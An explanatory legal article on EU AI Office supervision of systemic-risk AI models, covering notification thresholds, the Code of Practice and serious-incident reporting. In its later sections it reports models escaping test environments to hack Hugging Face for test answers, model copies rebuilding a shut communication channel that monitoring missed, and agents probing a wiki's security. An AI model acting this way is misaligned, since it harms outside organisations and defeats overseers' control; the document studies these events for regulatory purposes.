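# How the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models with systemic risk through mandated reports

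## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models and the office that enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V sets rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. For the most capable models, it tries to find out whether a model could cause large-scale harm and whether its developer is doing enough to prevent it. These harms include cyberattacks, AI that acts outside human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a European Commission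 press release on the start of enforcement in August 2026.

Developers hold most of the evidence. A developer knows how much computation went into training, what its own tests found and what its staff saw when something went wrong. An official in Brussels can try out the released product but sees little of the rest. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that the Office cannot assess compliance without reliable information on what a model can do and how its developer trained it. The Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, and a channel for businesses to complain about the developer of a model they build on, but most of the information has to come from the developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what they submit through a secure platform named EU SEND: notifications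 that a model belongs in the top tier, reports of serious incidents, safety documents and, from companies that have not signed the voluntary code, an account of how they intend to comply.

### The AI Office and the Commission

The European Commission holds the legal powers and acts through the AI Office, which is not a separate agency. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it has exclusive competence to enforce Chapter V. National regulators that need information about a model can ask the AI Office to request it for them. Christoph contrasts this centralized enforcement with data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement, which has been slow and uneven.

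The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. The guidelines matter because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Much of what follows is therefore the Commission's interpretation, which can be challenged in court.

### Which models and which companies

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different downstream systems. The definition has no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's indicative test, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model can meet these criteria without qualifying,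 or qualify without meeting them. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but falls outside the definition because it performs one narrow task.

A provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, but a provider outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, whether as a download, through a programming interface or inside an application.

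The strictest rules apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, here "systemic-risk models". Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities" and to a significant effect on the Union market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier set of answers, estimates that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can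 designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

Providers must count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, as well as the main training run, toward the 10^25 threshold. They may leave out computation spent on safety evaluations, on failed experiments and on training a larger "parent" model whose abilities they then distil into a smaller one. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and stay below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks to it.

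A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the threshold or once it becomes known that it will. The second trigger usually comes first because companies allocate computing power well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, with an acceptable error margin of 30%, and explains how the provider reached it. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, explains that early notification lets the AI Office anticipate a release and start talking to the provider beforehand. It adds that this matters most for models whose developers plan to publish them as open source, since safeguards are harder to impose after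 release.

When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. A more promising argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so the provider of a model somewhat above 10^25 FLOP may have a case as the most advanced models improve. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

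If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as equivalent to the most advanced models can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

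### The four duties in Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. (Open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless they are systemic-risk models.) Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission summarises in its questions and answers on the guidelines:

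- **Evaluate.** Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- **Assess and mitigate.** They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use.
- **Report incidents.** They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay.
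- **Secure.** They must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties are ongoing, and providers must assess risk throughout a model's life. The European Commission considers that life to begin with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and treats everything the same provider later builds on that run as the same model. A provider can combine routine monitoring with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions, such as a release.

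### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice supplies this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of systemic-risk models. Below, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code (a signatory) commits to writing a general document on how it manages systemic risk (the Framework), giving the AI Office a report on each model before release (the Model Report), and reporting serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

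Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs, but the Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting them. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. Following it does not give a company the legal presumption of conformity that harmonised European standards will provide once they exist. However, the Commission may count commitments under the Code in a provider's favour when it sets a fine.

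Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and a signature does not mean that a company has a systemic-risk model. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach.

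When the first list of signatories came out, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign the code of practice. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The European Commission says in the guidelines that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories keep to the Code, and it speaks of "increased trust" for them. Other providers have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they are doing. Christoph sees this difference in treatment as an incentive to sign, provided that the Office makes it visible.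 The incentive was weak for the first year because the Commission still lacked some of its powers, including the power to formally request information.

### When the duties and the powers began

| Date | What begins | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties; Commission decisions on which models are systemic-risk models | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to request information, evaluate models and require corrective measures; fines | Article 113 |
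| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply | Article 111(3) |

The gap between the first two dates comes from Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and lists exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the providers' duties, is one of those exceptions and applied a year earlier. The powers to demand information, evaluate models and require measures are in Chapter IX, which is not an exception, so those powers began on the general date. The power to fine providers of general-purpose models is in Article 101, part of Chapter XII. Most of that chapter applied early, but *EU AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the text that predates the amendments of July 2026, expressly excludes Article 101 from the early start. The Commission therefore had none of these powers from 2 August 2025, when the providers' duties began to apply,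 until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office had some authority during that year. Because Article 52 is part of Chapter V, the Commission could already designate models and could accept or reject a provider's argument that its model posed no systemic risk. Providers with a large model in training on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, the AI Office relied on cooperation. It invited providers who expected difficulties to come forward, and told signatories of the Code that it would presume good faith if they could not carry out every commitment immediately. Officials were not quite consistent about how far this leniency went. In the answers on the guidelines, the Office "will not consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments, but in the Commission's answers on signing the Code, it "will not necessarily" consider them to have done so.

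The Commission insisted throughout that the duties were binding even though it could not enforce them. It also announced that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording plainly covers a breach that continued into August 2026, but it is less clear whether it also covers one that began and ended within the preceding year.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before the powers were due to begin, but left these dates in place. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes, every provision that was not yet in force and that the Omnibus had not postponed would still start on 2 August 2026. The postponements that the European Commission lists in its press release concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that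 covers uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In the same press release, the Commission confirmed that the AI Office could now enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph expected this wider remit to strain an office already short of staff.

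The 2027 deadline may also cover new versions of older models. The European Commission applies it to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and it considers anything a provider builds on the same pre-training run to be the same model. An updated version released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 to comply, if the first model from its pre-training run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A model from a new run has no such grace period. Companies do not always disclose which of their releases share a run, so outsiders may be unable to tell which deadline applies to a given product.

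## What counts as a serious incident and how it is reported

The AI Office learns from incident reports about harm that a model has already caused or helped to cause. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act's definition of a serious incident determines whether a provider must file a report under Article 55(1)(c).

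### The four harms in Article 3(49)

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" or set a threshold for "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the definition in detail. It covers the separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55. But both duties use the same definition, so the draft is a good indication of how the Commission might interpret it for models.

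The definition of a serious incident begins with death and serious harm to a person's health. According to the Commission, serious harm includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay. It also includes psychological illness that prevents a person from functioning day to day, which could matter for chatbots that people confide in.

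Another ground is "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities, networks and systems that an essential service needs. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or interrupts social and economic activity. The Commission considers it irreversible if it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contaminates water, soil or air, or destroys essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. A power cut that engineers fully repair within hours would not qualify on this ground, however many households it affected, but it would qualify as harm to health if it killed or seriously injured people.

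The third harm is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The Act omits the word "serious" here, so a literal reading could cover a single unlawful decision. The European Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity and a credit-scoring system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action, but a court could still prefer the literal reading.

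The last item on the list is serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission considers damage to property serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the cost or loss of value should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. It also considers cultural value, people's livelihoods and whether the damage is permanent. For the environment, it looks at how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The draft has no rule on whether data or software counts as property, although much of what an AI agent could damage is digital.

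The definition's four categories cover only harm that has actually occurred. A model that evades its controls, or breaks into a computer without lasting damage, does not meet the definition on that basis alone. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. EU law limits that freedom, but the provider is still the first to judge whether an event was serious enough.

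### From AI systems to models

Article 3(49) concerns AI systems, while Article 55 binds providers of models. A model becomes a system when someone, often a different company, adds the interface and other software that people need to use it. If a software firm builds a hospital assistant on another company's model and the assistant fails, the malfunctioning system belongs to the software firm, so the model's provider could argue that the incident is not its own.

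Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers of general-purpose AI*, weakens that argument because it describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers incident reporting in Commitment 9. A signatory must report a serious incident if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, no matter who operated the system. The commitment covers the model's whole life, including its development.

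Unlike Article 3(49), Commitment 9 also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its provider's safeguards. Exfiltration covers both theft by an outsider and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

It is unclear whether a signatory must report a breach that causes none of the four harms in the Act. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to, say, serious damage to property. In that case the Code would only shorten the deadline for a report that the signatory already owed. But the drafters explicitly named stolen weights, and the theft of a model may harm nobody until someone misuses the copy. Signatories also agree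 to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The more convincing reading for signatories is therefore that they must report a breach even if it causes none of the four harms. A provider that has not signed is bound only by the Act, so it has a stronger case for not reporting such a breach.

Signatories must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, even if they have no proof. The Code does not define this phrase, but under the European Commission's draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. If the two are combined, a provider would need specific grounds for suspicion, such as logs in which its model issues the damaging command. The victim's use of the model would hardly be enough by itself. The provider would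 not have to finish its investigation before reporting, since the analysis of causes comes in later reports.

The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's "involvement" in the incident. It makes more sense to read this as when the signatory has grounds to think the model contributed, not when it learns that the model was running somewhere in the affected system. Under the second reading, a signatory could miss the deadline before it had any reason to suspect the model. However, the first reading lets the signatory largely decide when its own deadline begins.

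### Finding and reporting an incident

Signatories must look for incidents. Samwald and colleagues list methods for them to consider, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find bugs, privacy-preserving logs, and monitoring of public forums, software repositories and known malware. Signatories must also review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the companies that build on their models where to report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities. These measures must be in place before an incident occurs, because evidence is often scattered and may disappear before the signatory hears of any harm.

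For the report itself, the European Commission published a template on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists nine items of information:

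1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates;
2. the harm, and the person or group that suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available on the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
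9. any connected patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report covers items 1 to 7. If the provider does not yet know something, it must record the gap, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The deadline for this report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due after the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
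|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the drafters wrote "business days" elsewhere in the Code when they meant them. Signatories may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. Non-signatories have no fixed deadline but must report "without undue delay", the Act's general standard.

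While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, updating the initial report and adding items 8 and 9 as it learns more. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. Because an incident may stay unresolved for any length of time, a slow investigation can postpone the final report indefinitely as long as the intermediate reports continue. If several similar incidents occur close together, the signatory may cover them in one series of reports, but the deadlines for the earliest incident still apply. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

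The nine items do not include the date the provider became aware of its model's involvement. A report with only these items would not show whether it had arrived on time, so the AI Office would have to ask. act legal would also expect a field identifying the report as initial, intermediate or final. The Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for both the awareness date and the type of report.

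Signatories recognise in a recital of the Code that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission takes the same position. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which a company that notifies a data breach does not automatically face sanctions, but adds that whether the principle will hold in practice remains to be seen.

Under the statement, the AI Office should not treat the filing of a report as proof that the provider broke the law. The statement does not give the provider immunity, however, and nothing in its wording prevents the Commission from using the report's contents. If a provider writes that it knew a safeguard was weak, the Commission can ask why it released the model anyway. The statement also does not excuse a late or misleading report, and it would not bind a court hearing a victim's claim for damages. Hennis (2026)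 concludes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, that the recital makes a report "survivable", though not free of consequences.

### An invented example: a hospital network

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code released a systemic-risk model in January 2027. A software company has used the model to build an agent that maintains servers, and a group of five hospitals uses this agent. On 1 March, staff instruct the agent to free up storage space. It deletes patient records and some of the backups. The hospitals switch to paper, cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere.

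| Date in 2027 | What the provider knows | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Nothing | No deadline is running |
| Wednesday 3 March | The software company has sent logs in which the model issues the deletion commands. Nobody knows whether the remaining backups work | The deadlines start |
| Friday 5 March | Five hospitals have no access to their records. The reason for the model's behaviour is unknown | Initial report, with items 1 to 7 and a note of what is missing |
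| Tuesday 9 March | A patient died after a diverted ambulance arrived late | Report the death |
| Friday 2 April | The backups are unusable. Tests show that the model mistook live records for old copies | Intermediate report: permanent loss of data, first findings on the cause |
| Friday 30 April | Monitoring logs contain three similar errors that other customers caught in time. A correction is in testing | Intermediate report: the three near misses, progress on the correction |
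| Friday 14 May | The correction is in use, the hospitals have rebuilt what records they can, and the provider has reassessed the risk | The incident is resolved; 60 days begin |
| Tuesday 13 July | The investigation is complete | Last day for the final report, with all nine items |

In the initial report, the provider would give 1 March as the start date and state that the incident is continuing. It would name the model and describe the instruction, the deletions that followed, the harm to the hospitals and the logs. Under its response, it might write that it had suspended the agent's access to the model, and it might recommend that the authorities warn other hospitals that use the same product. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has stressed that providers must be precise about the measures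 they propose.

The two-day deadline is hard to apply in this example because it applies only to irreversible disruptions, and on 5 March nobody knows whether the records are gone for good. The Code covers cases where a signatory only suspects that its model caused the disruption, but it has no rule for when the signatory is unsure whether the disruption is irreversible. For high-risk systems, the European Commission advises providers in this position to file an initial report anyway, and a cautious signatory would do the same. If it waited until it was certain on 2 April, its report would be four weeks late.

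The deadline for reporting the death is unclear. Under the Code's wording, the ten days could run from 3 March, when the provider learned of its model's involvement in the incident, or from 9 March, when it first heard of the death. The deadline could therefore be 13 March or 19 March, so the provider would be wise to add the death to its report immediately.

If the backups had worked and the hospitals had restored everything on 4 March, the disruption would not have been irreversible and the two-day deadline would not have applied. If a delayed operation had seriously harmed a patient, the provider would have had 15 days to report it, until 18 March. If an attacker had used the model to break into the network, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 8 March. When an incident involves several harms, the initial report is due by the earliest applicable deadline.

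### Near misses, shared causes and harms known only downstream

If the hospitals had recovered their records and no patient had suffered, the event might have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The term does not appear in the Act, and neither the Act nor the Code requires a separate report of a near miss. Hennis points out that near misses still matter under the Code when signatories identify risks, reassess their Framework and update a Model Report. He overlooks item 9 of an incident report, which can also include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss late, in a document about something else, or only after a related incident has caused harm.

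A 2026 case shows how hard it can be to decide whether an event meets the threshold. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a message board. ABC Color cites four security researchers who counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) compared these events with the four harms in Article 3(49) and found that none clearly applied. Property damage came closest, but posts on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm.

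His comparison leaves out the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches. The researchers say some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Such an attempt is hardly a serious breach if it fails, but it might be if it succeeds.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the wiki. Regnier would not say when it arrived. Hennis adds that the Commission also did not name the provision under which OpenAI had filed it, so the report does not establish that the law required one. He suggests that the protection against an implied admission made it easier to report a doubtful case, and that a narrow reading would have looked bad after OpenAI had publicly promised to disclose more. This is plausible, but he is inferring the company's motives.

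Most serious harms have more than one cause. In the hospital example, better backups would have prevented the permanent loss, but the records would also have survived if the model had not deleted them. The model is therefore a cause under the Commission's test, even though the hospitals' weaknesses contributed. It would not be a cause if an unrelated attack had already destroyed the same records. The phrase "in its concrete form" also makes it harder for a provider to deny causation by arguing that a criminal who used its model would otherwise have used a competitor's, because the particular attack that took place still depended on the provider's model.

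The test does not transfer perfectly from high-risk systems to general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft guidance excludes harm that results from wrong or unexpected use by the people operating a system. It can do this because a high-risk system has an intended purpose against which to judge its use. General-purpose models have many uses, and misuse is one of the main risks that Article 55 covers. Commitment 9 has no such exclusion, and it lists cyberattacks, which are usually deliberate misuse. Causation is hardest to judge when a model is one influence among many, for example when a person with a long-standing illness deteriorates after months of conversations with a chatbot. The provider may then have to decide whether a suspicion is reasonable without seeing the person's medical records or knowing their circumstances.

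If only a downstream company knows of a harm, the model's provider has no deadline for reporting it. If the software company in the example had repaired its agent without telling the provider, the provider might never have found out. Commitment 9 requires signatories to tell downstream companies where they can report incidents, but it cannot require those companies to report them. Article 89(2) allows them to complain to the Commission about a model's provider, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains, but only if they suspect that the provider has broken its obligations. A company that doesn't know why its product failed may have no such suspicion, and it may not want to disclose the failure. Providers can detect some incidents in their own logs, but they have no logs to examine when customers download a model and run it on their own computers.

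Providers can fail to notice incidents caused by their own agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She was talking about agents that had escaped from test environments, where providers should be able to see more than they can in their customers' products.

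Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems. The system's provider has two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm, to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. Organisations that use such a system must immediately inform its provider of any serious incident they identify. Hennis notes that these high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the first company to be informed will be the system's provider, which may not be the company that made the model.

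## Whether incidents during testing must be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Both companies informed the European Commission, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act required them to. The Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market.

### The two incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off their safety restrictions for the test. The test should have stayed in a sealed environment, according to *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms. Instead, the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's engineers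 noticed the intrusion in mid-July, and the company reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its models' role later that month.

Two OpenAI models powered the agent, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. But OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), attributes the "broadest confirmed role in the incident" to an unreleased "internal-only research model".

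Two OpenAI employees said at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that copies of the model had been sharing information with one another inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI closed the channel, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the intrusion at Hugging Face followed. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank Centre for European Policy, that OpenAI's monitoring system seemingly failed to detect this behaviour. It came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage, so even a clear duty to report would have produced no report during those two months.

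It is less clear who was harmed besides Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) states that the incident also affected customers in the EU. It is a summary of the original report on the legal dispute, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the models stole no customer data. Both can be true, since a breach can affect customers without exposing their data.

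On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. The tests should have kept the models away from real systems, but the models had internet access. Anthropic said that Claude had neither escaped nor deliberately tried to escape. One of the three versions was Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, and a limited number of partners could already use it. Anthropic said it had contacted, or tried to contact, the three organisations.

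### What the companies told the Commission

The Commission heard about both incidents before the public did. On 31 July, officials told reporters that the two providers had informed them "bilaterally" and would send more information, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. One official said the Commission would consider whether to follow up "more formally", and in October it followed up with questions to both companies.

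Accounts differ on what kind of notice the companies gave. Știrile ProTV writes that they "reported" the incidents, and its Romanian version of the official's statement calls the two companies "providers who report the incidents". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews's account that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The accounts may refer to different documents, for example a first warning in July and others that followed.

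Neither word shows whether the law required a report. A company can report an event to an authority without being required to, and it can call a notice voluntary to avoid conceding that the law required one. A formal report under the Code of Practice would be easier to recognise because the Code specifies its contents and deadlines. The Commission distinguished between a formal report and informal contact in the RubyGems case. A briefing shortly before publication would therefore not show that either company had met the Code's requirements, if they applied.

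OpenAI filed an incident report, possibly a late one, on the German wiki that agents used as a message board. The case shows little about how OpenAI interprets the exemption for testing. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems, but this does not establish whether the company was training them, testing them or running them for customers. OpenAI's report might clarify this. For now, RubyGems is a better example than the wiki of an event that the Commission knew about without a formal report.

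### The argument that no report was due

Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident "likely falls outside the AI Act’s reporting regime". His argument has three premises:

1. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market or in service.
2. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.
3. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), binds providers of models that are on the market.

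The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) strengthens this argument. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. An unreleased model would then fall outside the definition, so Article 55 would not apply to it and it would need no exemption.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is more definite than Küsters. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents that escape during testing.

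Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main architects, have complained that the Act covers neither research and development nor testing. They say this leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of "dangerous experiments", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). They want new legislation to close the gap, which gives them a reason to emphasise it. A court would also give little weight to what legislators say about a text two years after adopting it. Still, Benifei's broad reading of the exemption is awkward for the Commission.

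Even if the exemption applies to these incidents, Article 2(8) still requires testing to comply with other EU law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Boursorama that the EU also has rules on cybersecurity and data protection. But those rules do not give the AI Office a report on why a model behaved as it did.

### Released models under test

GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so the premise that the model was unreleased is only partly true. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model is on the market, so it does not cover later tests, even internal ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance says OpenAI had a duty to secure Sol and report serious incidents involving it.

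The version of Sol under test lacked the usual safety restrictions, but it would still count as the same model that customers used, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. OpenAI would therefore have a weak case if it replied that the tested version was not the product customers used.

The same rule could apply to the internal research model. If OpenAI built it on the same pre-training run as Sol or another product in the EU, the Commission could regard it as a version of a model already on the market, and the exemption would not apply. If it came from a new run, it would be a separate, unreleased model. The rule could also give OpenAI until August 2027 to comply if Sol shares a run with a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. However, the guidelines containing the rule do not bind courts, and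 a court might think it odd to call two models with very different abilities the same model.

OpenAI could also argue that Sol contributed too little to the intrusion. But the Code also covers indirect involvement, so Sol need not have played the main part. The Commission would probably ask whether the intrusion would have happened in the same form without Sol. The finding that another model had the "broadest confirmed role" doesn't settle this, because Sol might have supplied an indispensable step or had no effect on the outcome.

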